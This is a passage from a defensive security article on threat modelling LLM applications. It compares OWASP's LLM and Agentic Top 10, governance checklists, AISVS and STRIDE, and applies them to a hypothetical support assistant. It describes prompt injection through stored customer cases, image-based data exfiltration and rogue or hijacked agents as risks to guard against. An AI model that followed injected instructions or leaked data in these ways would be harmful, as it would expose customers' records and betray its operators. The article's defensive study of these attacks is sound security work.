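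The low count for prompt injection seems at least as likely to result from how incidents are sorted and the limits of the databases as from strong defences. Prompt injection can still deserve first place, because it can affect any application that reads text from outsiders and can lead to most of the harms on the list. A team should not take the low count as evidence that its input filters work.

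### Why misinformation is common in the records

Misinformation has the widest gap on the list, in the opposite direction. Voters ranked it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident data. It finished seventh.

Invicti suspects that many teams still judge the risk of wrong answers by how people used language models in the past. OWASP's leaders point out that applications now use model output to call tools, write code and authorise actions, so a wrong answer can become a wrong action. In Invicti's hypothetical example, a coding assistant invents a security flaw and files an urgent ticket, and an engineer spends three hours looking for the flaw.

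Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, from another security vendor, attributes the gap to the voters' profession, because people who spend their days on attackers tend to overlook failures that involve no attacker. That seems right, but voters may also have read the question differently, since some probably regard a wrong answer as a quality problem and not a security one. Mend.io also says the records show that the most expensive failures have no attacker, but the published figures don't support this because OWASP counted incidents and not their cost.

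The databases may also overcount misinformation because people who receive a wrong answer can often recognise it, complain and show a screenshot, whereas an injected instruction in an old document may never be discovered. This difference in visibility could explain both the surplus of misinformation incidents and the shortage of injections, while the defence effect explains only the shortage. Misinformation would still matter, since a customer who acts on a wrong refund deadline loses money whether or not the databases overcount such cases.

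The seventh place is a compromise between two measurements of different things, so a team gains little from debating whether it should be fifth or ninth. The mitigations are more useful. Citadelo describes one that checks a generated claim against a reliable source before acting on it. The support assistant could apply this by comparing any refund deadline in a draft with the official policy before sending the reply.

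### The separate list for agents

OWASP published the Top 10 for Agentic Applications on December 9, 2025, a date given in CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*. The LLM list covers a model as a component inside an application. Once the model can call tools, keeps memory between sessions and causes effects in other systems, OWASP's leaders say, the risk moves to the agentic list. Its ten entries are:

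1. Agent Goal Hijack: an attacker changes what the agent is trying to achieve.
2. Tool Misuse and Exploitation: the agent uses a permitted tool in a harmful way.
3. Identity and Privilege Abuse: the agent acts with credentials that go beyond its task.
4. Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities: a tool, plug-in or other agent that it relies on is malicious or compromised.
5. Unexpected Code Execution: the agent runs code that nobody intended it to run.
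6. Memory and Context Poisoning: false or hostile material in its stored memory affects later work.
7. Insecure Inter-Agent Communication: agents accept forged or altered messages from each other.
8. Cascading Failures: one error spreads through connected agents and systems.
9. Human-Agent Trust Exploitation: people approve or believe something because the agent presents it convincingly.
10. Rogue Agents: an agent departs from its intended role and continues to act.

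Several entries in the agentic list restate risks from the LLM list from the agent's side. Goal hijacking, for instance, often begins with prompt injection. The main additions concern matters that a list about one model handles poorly, such as whose identity an agent uses, what it remembers, how agents affect each other and how much people trust them. For example, the LLM list recommends human approval for high-impact actions, and the agentic list adds the risk that a bad output misleads the approver.

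The boundary between the two lists is blurred. Excessive Agency, third on the LLM list, hardly applies to a model without tools, and OWASP cross-references the two lists there. Respan reports that many real incidents fall on the boundary and that OWASP advises reading both lists. Mend.io suggests ignoring the boundary when listing a company's AI components and asking whether each one can call tools, whether it keeps information between sessions, and what it can write to. The support assistant looks up records, retrieves closed cases months later and emails customers, so its team needs both lists.

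### What a rank can tell a team

The ranking describes applications in general, so a category's position may not reflect its risk to a particular application. For example, a model without tools cannot have excessive agency, however high that category ranks. Respan therefore advises teams to go through the ten categories and name the feature that exposes their application to each one. If a team can't name a feature, either the category does not apply or the team has overlooked part of its system.

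Ranks also depend on how OWASP defines its categories. Unbounded Consumption now includes outages, excessive bills and copied models. If OWASP had kept those as three categories, each would probably have collected fewer votes and incidents. Ranks do not show the size of the gaps between categories, so the fourth and fifth may be almost level or far apart.

Eric argues that there is no general order for making repairs. In OWASP's diagram, attacks move inwards and defences work outwards from the centre, so a team should first decide which harm would be worst for it. Leaked customer records are probably worse than a large bill for the support desk, but the bill might be worse for a free public chatbot with no private data.

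Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, doubts that agency belongs so high on the list. He told ReversingLabs that an AI system needs agency to find and repair its own faults, so restricting that agency leaves an organisation less secure. He also expects companies to respond to the list by adding more approval gates, and thinks they would do better to detect failures quickly and learn from them. His argument may have some force for systems that maintain software, but it has little for the support assistant, which can still answer a customer when its lookups are limited to that customer.

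The list is more dependable as a reminder of what a team has not considered. Before opening the 2026 edition, Eric wrote down the three risks he thought most important: prompt injection, excessive permissions and revealing too much. They matched four of the ten categories. He missed supply chain, poisoning, unbounded consumption and misinformation, among others. He noticed that his guesses all concerned a single request, whereas poisoned data arrives earlier and a wrong answer does harm when someone believes it. This is one person's experiment, but he had just written two articles on securing LLM applications, and a product team without that background would probably miss at least as much.

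A ranking can also help a team without its own evidence decide where to look first, or persuade a manager that tool permissions deserve a week's work. Once the team has examined its design, its findings should count for more than the published order.

### The list applied to the support assistant

The table matches the assistant's five flaws to the closest categories on both lists.

| Flaw | LLM Top 10, with 2026 rank | Agentic Top 10 |
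|---|---|---|
| Draft page loads images from any address | Improper Output Handling (10), causing Sensitive Information Disclosure (2) | No close match |
| Lookup tool reads every customer's record | Excessive Agency (3) | Identity and Privilege Abuse |
| Closed cases return to the store unchecked | Prompt Injection (1), Data and Model Poisoning (5), Vector and Embedding Weaknesses (9) | Memory and Context Poisoning |
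| No log links an action to the text behind it | None | None |
| Policy replies go out unreviewed | Misinformation (7), Excessive Agency (3) | Cascading Failures, if a wrong reply returns as a precedent |

The image flaw shows why a team should not simply work down the list. It belongs to the last category, yet it can leak customer data and is easy to fix. A team that stopped after the top five might still find the flaw while reviewing Sensitive Information Disclosure, but only if they asked how data could leave through an image.

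Excessive Agency applies directly to the lookup tool, but one of OWASP's standard remedies could mislead the team. Citadelo summarises that remedy as running tools with the user's permissions instead of the agent's. The assistant's logged-in user is a staff member who may open any customer's record, so following the advice literally would change nothing. The tool should have the permissions of the customer who wrote the email, as in David C's rule about whose text the model is processing.

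The list covers the case store better than the canvas, which only labelled some inputs as untrusted. The list's 2026 entries on injection and poisoning describe material that an application saves and later retrieves. However, three categories fit the store, so if a team divides the list among its members, each may assume that someone else has covered it. Memory and Context Poisoning on the agentic list describes the flaw more directly, because the assistant uses its closed cases as a form of memory.

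For policy replies, the Misinformation entry would lead the team to ask whether the answer is true, and the Excessive Agency entry would lead it to ask why nobody approves the answer. Either question would make the team reconsider its exemption. Misinformation is ninth in the 2025 edition, so readers might have stopped before reaching it.

The missing log has no obvious place on either list. OWASP's older Top 10 for web applications has a category for logging failures, but in the LLM list logging appears as a way to limit damage from other risks. A reviewer who asks the ten questions might not discover that the assistant keeps no link between an action and its cause. The omission weakens the list's advice. Dave Hayes of the identity company FusionAuth told ReversingLabs that if a fooled agent can reach only one record, "you've turned a breach into a log entry", but the support assistant has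 no log to hold that entry. Maccherone's case for quick feedback also applies, since staff can't learn from a failure they can't trace.

If the team adds the log, it will have to review the second-ranked category again. The log will contain every email and customer record the model reads, and OWASP lists logs among the places confidential data can leak from.

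## Checklists and what a ticked item establishes

Checklists are good at catching omissions such as a missing log. The canvas and OWASP's Top 10 don't include logging, but an OWASP governance checklist, a university's review questions and a new verification standard all do. How much a tick beside "logging" establishes depends on how the item is worded and who checked it.

### The OWASP governance checklist

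Dunn (2024), in *LLM AI Cybersecurity & Governance Checklist*, wrote for executives, lawyers and privacy staff as well as security teams. The team behind the OWASP Top 10 released version 1.0 on February 19, 2024. It has thirteen areas:

1. Adversarial risk: what competitors and attackers do with AI, and whether older controls, such as recognising a caller's voice before resetting a password, still work.
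2. Threat modelling.
3. AI asset inventory: which AI services and data sources the company has, and who owns them.
4. Training for staff in AI security and privacy.
5. Business cases.
6. Governance: who is responsible, and which data people may put into which tools.
7. Legal: warranties, contracts, copyright, liability and insurance.
8. Regulatory: which laws apply, especially to hiring and to monitoring employees.
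9. Using or implementing LLM solutions: access control, input and output security, monitoring and suppliers.
10. Testing, evaluation, verification and validation.
11. Model cards and risk cards, which are documents describing a model's training, limits and dangers.
12. Retrieval-augmented generation.
13. AI red teaming, meaning simulated attacks.

These areas contain roughly 80 boxes. The legal and regulatory areas have 24 of them, while the ninth area, where most of the design questions are, has 14. Some boxes have no right or wrong answer, such as those under business cases, which list possible benefits like a better customer experience. The two boxes under retrieval are links to further reading, so they do not directly check for the support assistant's most unusual flaw, which is in its retrieval store.

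Threat modelling appears twice in the checklist, as an area of its own and as the first box in the ninth area, which covers the model's components and the system's trust boundaries (the lines where data passes between parties trusted to different degrees). A team therefore can't honestly complete the checklist without threat modelling. Dunn calls threat modelling before deployment the most cost-effective way to find and reduce risks.

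The threat modelling area, however, offers little help with building a threat model. One of its seven questions is about how attackers might use generative AI for more convincing phishing, which concerns the company's general exposure, not the product under review. Five are yes-or-no questions about the company's abilities, such as whether it can detect malicious inputs.

### Questions for a conversation

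The University of Illinois' *Cybersecurity, Large Language Model (LLM) Code Review Discussion Questions* have no boxes to tick. When a development team at the university requests a review, the security staff usually begin by discussing the questions with the team's senior developers. The questions follow the ten categories in OWASP's 2025 list and also cover three older categories that OWASP has since merged into others, in case teams still find them useful.

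Most of the questions begin with "how" or "what". One is how the team enforces access rules between the model and external data sources. The developers have to describe the mechanism instead of just answering yes. For the support assistant, they would have to say that the model supplies the customer number, and a good reviewer would challenge that.

The quality of the questions varies. Under Improper Output Handling, the university gives the example of a model whose formatted output runs code in a user's browser, but none of the six questions covers where the output goes or which program displays it. They are about the model's origin, filtering, anonymised training data, monitoring, scheduled reviews and logging. The two questions under Unbounded Consumption are about protecting the model and whether it has a watermark. The more useful questions on consumption, about limits on volume, are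 in an appendix on an older category.

Open-ended questions also need someone who can judge the answers. If a developer says that the closed cases are trustworthy because they are the company's own records, one reviewer will ask who wrote the text in them and another will move on. The university's page gives no pass mark, so two reviews of the same design may reach different results.

### Requirements that someone can test

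The AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS) is OWASP's attempt to remove that dependence on the reviewer. It is modelled on the ASVS, OWASP's older standard for web applications. The latest stable version, 1.0, has 191 requirements by OWASP's count, in twelve chapters. Their topics include training data, access control, stored memory, agents and logging. Work on version 1.01 has begun.

Each requirement belongs to one of three levels. Level 1 is a baseline for every AI system, Level 2 is for products that face customers or process personal data, and Level 3 is for critical infrastructure and other attractive targets. The support assistant needs Level 2, which OWASP also recommends for most production systems.

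The preface to a draft of AISVS 1.0 (*序文*, "Preface", in a partly Japanese edition) explains the rules for wording a requirement. Each one begins with "Verify that", and a reviewer must be able to confirm it objectively by testing, inspection or audit. The AISVS excludes aspirations and leaves general application security to the ASVS and governance to other frameworks, so a team that uses it alone will miss ordinary web flaws.

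The standard changed a good deal before its release. A listing for a June 2026 conference talk by its project leads, Sulin, Memisyazici and colleagues (2026), described more than 400 requirements in 14 chapters, over twice as many requirements as in the stable version. Because requirement codes can change between versions, OWASP asks people to include the version when they cite a requirement, as in v1.0-C9.4.3.

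That code refers to this requirement: "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." A reviewer can check this in minutes by comparing the schedule with the dates when the credentials last changed. But if the support assistant's lookup tool gets a new password every week, it passes even though it can still read every customer's record. A requirement that is easy to test can cover only a small part of the danger.

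### Rewriting one weak item

Many home-made checklists contain an item like "outputs are validated". The support assistant's team could tick it in good faith because the application checks that each case category is one of the twelve allowed values, even though the draft page would still load images from anywhere.

A draft of the AISVS chapter on outputs, translated into Japanese as *C07 モデル動作、出力制御、安全保証 (Model Behavior, Output Control & Safety Assurance)*, has a much better version. The reviewer verifies that the application checks every output against a strict schema (a formal description of the permitted structure) and rejects any that don't match. The reviewer can test this by feeding the application a malformed output.

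It would not catch the image leak, though. A reply to a customer is free text, so the schema can require little more than a string, and an image reference is a valid string. Another requirement in the draft is more relevant, since it covers whether the components that process the output treat it as untrusted, but the team still has to work out which components those are.

For the support assistant, the item could read as follows:

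Before the draft page displays a reply, the server removes every image whose address is not on the approved list. To test this, the reviewer puts two image references directly into a test draft, one to an approved address and one to an outside address that the reviewer controls, and opens the page. The test passes if the approved image loads and the outside address receives no request. The reviewer files the test draft, the outside server's log, the software version and the date.

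This names a place (the draft page), a test with a definite result, and the evidence to keep. The reviewer edits the draft directly because the model might ignore a malicious instruction sent by email, and the page would then pass untested. The approved image guards against a similar mistake, since a broken page that loaded no images would also send no request to the outside server.

The longer item takes perhaps half an hour to check, compared with a few seconds for the short one. It covers only one page and one way of leaking data, which is less than a reader might assume the short one covers. If staff also receive drafts by email, their mail program may load the image, and the team needs another item for that.

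### Does a completed checklist show that a design is secure?

Few people would defend this claim outright, but a manager who approves a launch because every box has a tick is relying on it. The argument has four premises:

1. The list contains every control that the system needs.
2. A yes means that the control works well enough.
3. Each control acts everywhere that the system needs it.
4. The list and the answers are still up to date.

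If all four were true, the design would be about as secure as anyone could expect. But each can be false even when everyone involved is honest.

The most obvious problem with a checklist is what it leaves out. Dunn says the OWASP checklist is not exhaustive and tells organisations to extend it for their own use. The writer of a general list has no particular reason to think of a case store like the support assistant's. Checklists also cover controls one at a time, but the support assistant's unreviewed policy replies do more harm because closed cases return to the store.

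The second premise fails when the answer is a matter of degree. One item on the OWASP checklist is "Can the business detect and neutralize harmful or malicious inputs?" Amazon's filter caught about 88% of the malicious prompts in the *Spikee* tests, so a company that used it could answer yes or no with some justification. Whether 88% is good enough depends on what the other 12% of prompts can do once they reach the model.

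A graded scale reduces this problem, but the scores still depend on who assigns them. RAID-AI, a free tool for judging how well AI systems would withstand ransomware, has users rate each control from zero to five. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Framework Puts Ransomware Resilience for AI Systems in Focus*, the tool does not independently check these ratings. A four from the team that built a control may therefore be weaker evidence than a three from someone who tried to break it.

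A control can also be present but in the wrong place. AWS guidance on agents describes a common mistake, which is to validate what the user types but not the web pages, documents and other material that the application retrieves. A team that does this can still tick the box for input validation. In the support assistant, a filter that scans incoming emails doesn't fully protect the case store. Cases that staff closed before the team installed the filter were never scanned, and the filter may have let through content that only a later version would recognise. The team needs a second check when the application retrieves a case.

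A checklist and the answers to it can both go out of date. Dunn's checklist says that the EU's AI Act will apply in 2025 at the earliest, which a lawyer will notice and correct. Reviewers will find it harder to notice that none of its boxes covers agents, a model's ability to call tools, or memory that lasts between sessions.

OWASP does not appear to have revised the checklist to cover agentic applications. The current version, 1.1, is dated May 7, 2024 on the page for OWASP's *LLM Applications Cybersecurity and Governance Checklist v1.1* (2024), which lists a guide to securing agentic applications as a separate resource. In its September announcement of new resources, OWASP (2026) pointed to the Agentic Top 10 and to the Agent Control Standard, a newly donated project about enforcing limits on agents while they run, but did not mention the 2024 checklist. A company that adopted the checklist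 in 2024 and then gave its chatbot access to tools could fill it in again today and find no question about the change.

Checklist answers go out of date faster than the checklist itself. The tick beside the draft page applies to only one version of the page, and a developer who redesigns it next month may remove the image block without knowing that a review relied on it. This is why it is useful to record the software version with the evidence.

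### What a checklist is good for

Defenders of checklists can reply to these objections that good checklist writers don't claim a completed list proves security. Dunn, for example, makes no such claim. Her reasons for using a checklist are modest: more uniform work, clearer objectives and fewer missed details. She cites no measurements to support them.

The strongest argument for checklists is that one honest "no" can establish that a design has a flaw. A support assistant without a usable log, for example, has that problem whatever else is true of it. Answering "yes" to every question doesn't rule out a flaw that nobody asked about, so a team uses a checklist well when it looks for the noes. It can do this in an afternoon without a specialist.

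Lists also make reviews repeatable. A company with thirty products can't send its best security engineer to every design meeting, but if two teams answer the same 191 requirements, it can compare their results. The same applies to buying software, where OWASP suggests customers refer to specific requirements when they assess a supplier.

In *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, Beard argues to security managers that auditors also need a record. A board can approve an AI policy and a committee can review a risk register, he writes, but neither shows that the controls work. He recommends using the standard as a library of controls for design reviews and threat modelling, and warns against filling it in once a year. Beard works for a consultancy that sells such testing, but the distinction between a policy and a tested control holds regardless.

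When a checklist is used may matter as much as what it contains. Blueinfy's *Building Secure AI Systems Starts Before the First Prompt* (2026) reports that when the firm sent clients questionnaires based on the AISVS before or during development, the clients' teams found gaps while still designing the affected parts and had less to redesign later. Blueinfy, another consultancy, gives no figures and describes no comparison group. It considers the main value of the standard to be the conversation it starts between developers, business owners and security staff, which is also the argument for the Illinois questions. A reviewer can easily combine the two kinds of document by first asking how something works and then looking for the requirement that would test the answer.

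### A European standard with a design phase

Governments and standards bodies now publish their own lists. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) published EN 304 223, a set of baseline security requirements for AI systems, on January 15, 2026. IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* reports that national standards organisations approved it in a formal vote, which gives it more weight as a reference than the technical specification it replaces.

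Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026) describes a standard with 13 principles across five phases of a system's life: design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. The standard covers generative AI and applies to suppliers, companies that build products from others' models, and those that operate the products. The threats it addresses include indirect prompt injection and data poisoning.

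Its principles derive from a code of practice that the UK government published in January 2025. The code's four design-phase principles say that organisations should make staff aware of threats to AI, design for security as well as function and performance, evaluate the threats to the system and manage the risks, and make it possible for people to take responsibility for what the system does. The code therefore also requires threat evaluation, and a team needs some method for doing it before it can claim to comply.

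The principle on human responsibility applies most directly to the support assistant. Staff who approve a draft can take responsibility for it only if they can see what it was based on, and nobody has that responsibility for the policy replies that go out without approval. But a principle is harder to test than an AISVS requirement, and two companies could build very different products and both claim to follow the same principle.

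### The checklist applied to the support assistant

Suppose the support assistant's team completes the 2024 OWASP checklist honestly but quickly. The table shows the box closest to each flaw and the answer the team would probably give.

| Flaw | Closest box | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Draft page loads images from any address | How the application filters, sanitises and approves outputs | Yes, because staff approve most drafts |
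| Lookup tool reads every customer's record | Least-privilege access controls | Yes, because the tool can only read |
| Closed cases return to the store unchecked | Catalogue of AI data sources and their sensitivity | Yes, listed as confidential |
| No log links an action to the text behind it | Monitoring, logging and auditing | Yes, or a useful no |
| Policy replies go out unreviewed | How the application filters, sanitises and approves outputs | Partly, which reopens the exemption |

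The team could tick the checklist items and still miss the first three flaws. For example, the catalogue of data sources records how sensitive the stored data is, which matters if somebody steals it, but the flaw concerns who can write to the store. An entry that says "past cases, confidential, owned by customer support" is correct but makes the store look safer than it is.

One governance item comes close to flagging the lookup tool. Dunn writes that models should use only data classified for the lowest access level of any user of the system. If the users are the staff, the tool passes, because every member of staff may open any record. If customers also count as users, since they write the emails, the model can't read customer records and the product can't work. The sensible design is between these two, giving the model access to one customer's record for each email, but the item doesn't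 provide for it.

This checklist item is the first with a real chance of exposing the logging gap. It covers an understanding of automation, logging and auditing, so a conscientious reviewer would try to trace one sent reply back to its causes and fail. A hurried reviewer would see that the company records when each reply went out and tick the box. Wording the item as "Pick a reply from last week and list the emails and old cases that were in the model's input" would have prevented that, because the reviewer could see whether the team produced the list.

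There is no separate box for false answers, although Dunn discusses hallucinations in the introduction. The wording about approval still helps, because the team has to explain an exemption instead of just confirming that approval exists.

The Illinois questions would work better for the lookup tool and the case store, where a reviewer asks how the team validates its "data and knowledge sources". They would probably also expose the missing log, since one asks who reviews the logs of sensitive actions, and when. Blueinfy's article includes a question about keeping prompts, context and memory separate between users, which directly addresses the store's problem. The Illinois review would miss the image leak unless someone noticed the example about formatted output.

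The discussion so far leaves out the first box in the ninth area, which is for a threat model of the components and trust boundaries. A team that has done this work may have found all five flaws before reaching any other box, but a team that has only talked about security for twenty minutes can tick the same box, and the completed sheet would not show the difference. To check, an auditor should ask to see the drawing of the components and trust boundaries.

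## STRIDE applied to an LLM application

STRIDE, which Microsoft developed to check its own products, starts with the drawing that an auditor should ask for. Shostack (2008), in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, dates the company's first written method for threat modelling to 1999. Early versions relied on brainstorming, but even experts missed things and got different results between sessions. Many engineers could not make sense of the instruction to "think like an attacker", which Shostack compares to telling security experts to think like a professional chef.

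STRIDE gives the team six types of threat to look for. In *Threat Modeling*, a November 2006 article in Microsoft's developer magazine, Hernan, Lambert and colleagues pair each type with the security property it breaks.

| Threat | Property | What the property requires |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | The system knows who its users are, or knowingly accepts anonymous ones |
| Tampering | Integrity | Only appropriate people change data and resources, in appropriate ways |
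| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Nobody can do something and later deny it |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Only the intended people can see the data |
| Denial of service | Availability | The system is ready when people need it |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | The system explicitly allows or denies each user access |

The team draws the system, checks each part for the threats that apply to it, and decides how to respond to each one. It repeats this until it can accept the remaining risk. Shostack ranks the responses from most to least preferred: redesign the system, use a standard defence such as access control lists, invent a new defence (with caution), or accept the risk under the company's policies. Finally, the team validates the model, for instance by checking that the diagram still matches the code.

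### Drawing the support assistant

A data-flow diagram has four kinds of element. External entities are people and systems outside the team's control. Processes are running code, data stores hold data at rest, and data flows are arrows that show where information moves.

The support assistant has two external entities, customers and staff. Its five processes are the model, the lookup function, the send function, the internal web page, and the application that assembles the model's input and runs the tool calls. Its three stores are the customer records, the past cases and a log of actions. Sixteen flows connect them.

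| Flow | From | To | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer | Application | Email |
| 2 | Past cases | Application | Similar old cases |
| 3 | Application | Model | Instructions, email, old cases and any record, as one text |
| 4 | Model | Application | A draft, or a request to use a tool |
| 5 | Application | Lookup function | The customer number that the model chose |
| 6 | Customer records | Lookup function | The record |
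| 7 | Lookup function | Application | The record |
| 8 | Application | Web page | Draft for approval |
| 9 | Web page | Staff | Draft on screen |
| 10 | Staff | Web page | Approval, edits, closing of a case |
| 11 | Web page | Send function | Approved reply |
| 12 | Application | Send function | Policy reply that skips approval |
| 13 | Send function | Customer | Reply |
| 14 | Web page | Past cases | Closed case, including the customer's words |
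| 15 | Application | Action log | Time of each reply and lookup |
| 16 | Action log | Web page | Log entries |

A hurried team would probably leave out flows 14 and 16. Hernan and colleagues have a rule of thumb that catches both, which is that every store needs a writer and a reader. In their example, sales data enters a database and nobody reads it. They insist on drawing a reader, even if a designer might call it out of scope.

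Under this rule, the support assistant's team has to find out who fills the store of past cases, and those people include customers. It also has to ask who reads the action log and what they could learn from it. The team can therefore find two of the five flaws before it considers any threats.

The team then marks the trust boundaries as dotted lines. Hernan and colleagues describe a boundary as the border between trusted and untrusted elements and call it perhaps the most subjective part of the diagram. Shostack's definition, which places a boundary wherever the two sides operate at different privilege levels, is easier to apply. One boundary separates customers from the company's systems (flows 1 and 13), and another separates staff from the web page (flows 9 and 10). A team that thinks of the model as one more program would leave it inside the company's boundary, next to the past cases.

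Some theorists would ignore data flows inside a trust boundary, while some practitioners object that anything can fail. Hernan and colleagues sympathise with both views, and they examine the exposed flows first and spend less effort on the inner ones.

Two analyses of a healthcare assistant are less cautious. Nagaraja and Bahsi, in *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System*, a 2025 conference paper, generally exclude components inside a boundary from direct analysis. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), which builds on their work, assumes that flows inside a boundary are secure because the components trust each other. Despite their own rule, Nagaraja and Bahsi do examine a store of users' prompts that lies inside the same boundary as the programs that read it, and they list injected metadata among its threats. A support desk that followed the rule would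 skip flow 2, which carries customers' old messages into the model's input.

### Ninety-one checks

Not every threat applies to every element. Shostack explains that the standard mapping of threats to elements came from an unpublished analysis of vulnerability records, which showed that each type of element tends to be vulnerable to certain threats.

| Element | Threats to check | Checks for each | Number in the assistant | Total |
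|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process | All six | 6 | 5 | 30 |
| Data store | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Data flow | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | 3 | 16 | 48 |
| External entity | Spoofing, repudiation | 2 | 2 | 4 |

If a diagram has P processes, S data stores, F data flows and E external entities, the team makes 6P + 3S + 3F + 2E checks. For the support assistant, that is 30 + 9 + 48 + 4 = 91. Shostack adds repudiation for stores that serve as logs, since an attacker may delete entries to hide an action, which raises the total to 92. Each check may find several threats or none.

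The number of checks grows quickly. Nagaraja and Bahsi's diagram has seven processes, four data stores, 33 data flows and five external entities, so the formula gives 163 checks. They also check every store for repudiation, which brings the total to 167. They published the results for only one element of each kind, which covers 15 checks, because they lacked space. Shostack writes that a typical diagram at Microsoft has between 10 and 150 elements.

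This is called STRIDE-per-element. In the other variant, STRIDE-per-interaction, the analyst takes two connected elements and the flow between them and looks for threats to that exchange. Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, describe the main difference as the order in which the analyst goes through the diagram. The per-interaction variant has a larger mapping table and, according to its documentation, is hard to use without a reference chart. Nagaraja and Bahsi chose the per-element variant because it ties each threat to a component and is easier to explain to people without a technical background. Experiments have not clearly shown which variant works better.

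An analyst applying STRIDE per element may conclude that the lookup tool works correctly, since it returns the record for the number it receives, but the per-interaction method requires the analyst to consider that the application passes on a number the model chose.

*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), a source-code audit of agents that run on a user's own machine, records threats in a similar form. Each entry names the boundary, the data that crosses it, the privileged operation on the other side, and the component in between. For the support assistant, an entry would name the boundary from the model to the application, a customer number as the data, reading a record as the operation, and the code that runs tool calls as the component. The audit also lists the threats it excluded, with reasons, which is worth copying because later reviewers can then see whether a missing threat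 was considered and rejected or just overlooked.

### Working through the model, the past cases and the lookup function

The table gives one plausible threat for each check on three elements.

| Threat | Model | Past cases | Lookup function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | A fake service answers in the model's place | Not checked | Another program poses as the application |
| Tampering | Text in an email or old case changes what the model does | Customers' words enter the store when staff close a case | An attacker's text decides which customer number arrives |
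| Repudiation | Nobody can show which text led to an output | Not checked | The log shows that the function opened a record, but not for whom |
| Information disclosure | The model repeats details from another customer's case | A search returns other customers' cases | The function returns a record unrelated to the email |
| Denial of service | Very long emails use up the quota | Many near-identical cases crowd out useful ones | A flood of lookups slows the database |
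| Elevation of privilege | A customer who may only write emails gets the use of the assistant's tools | Not checked | A customer obtains records that only staff may open |

The STRIDE categories that apply to the model depend on how the team draws it. Nagaraja and Bahsi ran a pre-trained model on their own infrastructure and drew it as a process, because it actively handles input and they controlled its operation. Drawing it as a data store would have removed spoofing and elevation of privilege from the analysis. If they had rented the model from a provider, they would have drawn it as an external entity and considered mainly spoofing and repudiation.

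Under that convention, a team that rents the support assistant's model would skip four of the six threats for the component that strangers can influence most easily. The team might still identify prompt injection as tampering with the incoming email, as Nagaraja and Bahsi do, but it would do better to draw the model as a process regardless of who runs it.

For the past cases, integrity is a more helpful term than "tampering", the threat to it. "Tampering" suggests an intruder who alters records, but here staff close a case and the page saves it as intended. Integrity requires that only appropriate people change the data, in appropriate ways, so the team has to decide whether a customer is an appropriate person to write text that the model will read while answering someone else. Under Shostack's order of preference, the team should first consider a redesign, such as storing a short summary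 written by staff instead of the customer's own words.

The lookup function is vulnerable to both information disclosure and elevation of privilege, and the second category leads more directly to the cause. Authorisation means allowing or denying a particular user, so it requires the user's identity. The flaw is that the function can identify only the application that called it, not the person whose email started the request.

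Suppose the team fixes this by having the application choose the customer number from the sender's address. The function can then open only one record for each email, but the design now relies on the address being genuine. Spoofing is one of the two threats STRIDE checks for an external entity such as the customer, and an attacker can forge a sender's address and ask for the answer to go elsewhere. The application therefore needs to verify the sender before it opens a record. Fixes can introduce problems like this, which is why Hernan and colleagues tell teams to repeat the process after each round of fixes.

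### Which of the five flaws appear

| Flaw | Check that raises it | Found? |
|---|---|---|
| Draft page loads images from any address | Information disclosure at the web page | Only if somebody knows that browsers fetch images unprompted |
| Lookup tool reads every customer's record | Elevation of privilege and information disclosure at the lookup function | Yes |
| Closed cases return to the store unchecked | Tampering with the past cases | Yes, if flow 14 is on the diagram |
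| No log links an action to the text behind it | Repudiation | Yes, eight times |
| Policy replies go out unreviewed | None | No |

STRIDE works best on gaps like the missing log. Repudiation applies to all five processes, both external entities and the log itself, so the team would have to overlook the same gap eight times to miss it.

Finding the image leak depends on knowledge that the team may not have. The check on the web page raises the possibility that data escapes, but the diagram shows no route for it because nobody designed one. The team would add an outside web server as a third external entity, with a flow from the page to it, only after learning how the attack works. These additions would require five more checks.

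Hernan and colleagues expected this problem. They tell teams to research how each threat applies to the technology they use, and to prepare lists of leading questions. In their sales example, a full pass through the diagram did not reveal one attack, which was found only by asking whether the flow had time stamps or counters. Without those, a salesperson could submit the same figures twice and win a trip. For the support assistant, the canvas's item about blocking images would serve as the leading question.

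Checking parts separately can also miss threats. Hernan and colleagues concede that nobody can show that individually safe components remain safe together, and that threats often appear only when systems are joined. The 91 checks do not reveal that a wrong reply can be retrieved from the store as a precedent, because that depends on how several elements interact.

### Prompt injection under several letters

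Analysts who apply STRIDE to LLM applications disagree about which category prompt injection belongs to. Nagaraja and Bahsi file it under tampering, once for the flow from the user and once for the model. Sophos' *Unravelling the attack surface of AI systems* lists it under both spoofing and tampering. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of threats and defences, assigns most risks to more than one category, including eight of the eleven it lists for an agent that assists a user. It classifies a malicious email that makes an agent run code as tampering, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

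STRIDE's categories name the effects of an attack, while prompt injection is a means of attack, so it can fall under several categories. Some people take this as a sign that STRIDE does not fit language models, but older means of attack are just as broad. Hernan and colleagues point out that a buffer overflow, which lets an attacker overwrite a program's memory, can be used to elevate privileges or alter paycheck data. They advise teams not to worry much about terminology and say that a little redundancy is great.

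The duplication can be useful. Prompt injection appeared at two points in Nagaraja and Bahsi's diagram, so they could place a countermeasure at each, a filter on incoming text and further training of the model. Security staff usually handle the filter and data scientists the training, and the two groups often work separately.

Ambiguity about which STRIDE category a threat belongs in causes problems when teams count threats. A team that reports eleven threats when it has found one injection with several effects overstates what it found, and two teams can compare their results only if they assign threats to categories by the same rule. The word "tampering" also would not suggest to a newcomer that an email can instruct the program that reads it.

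### The wrong answer that nobody attacked

When the model invents a refund deadline, none of the six properties fails. Nobody has impersonated anyone or changed any data, the log is no less reliable than before, no confidential information has leaked, the system is available, and the customer has gained no extra access. Integrity arguably fails once the invented deadline enters the store as a closed case, but by then a customer has already received it.

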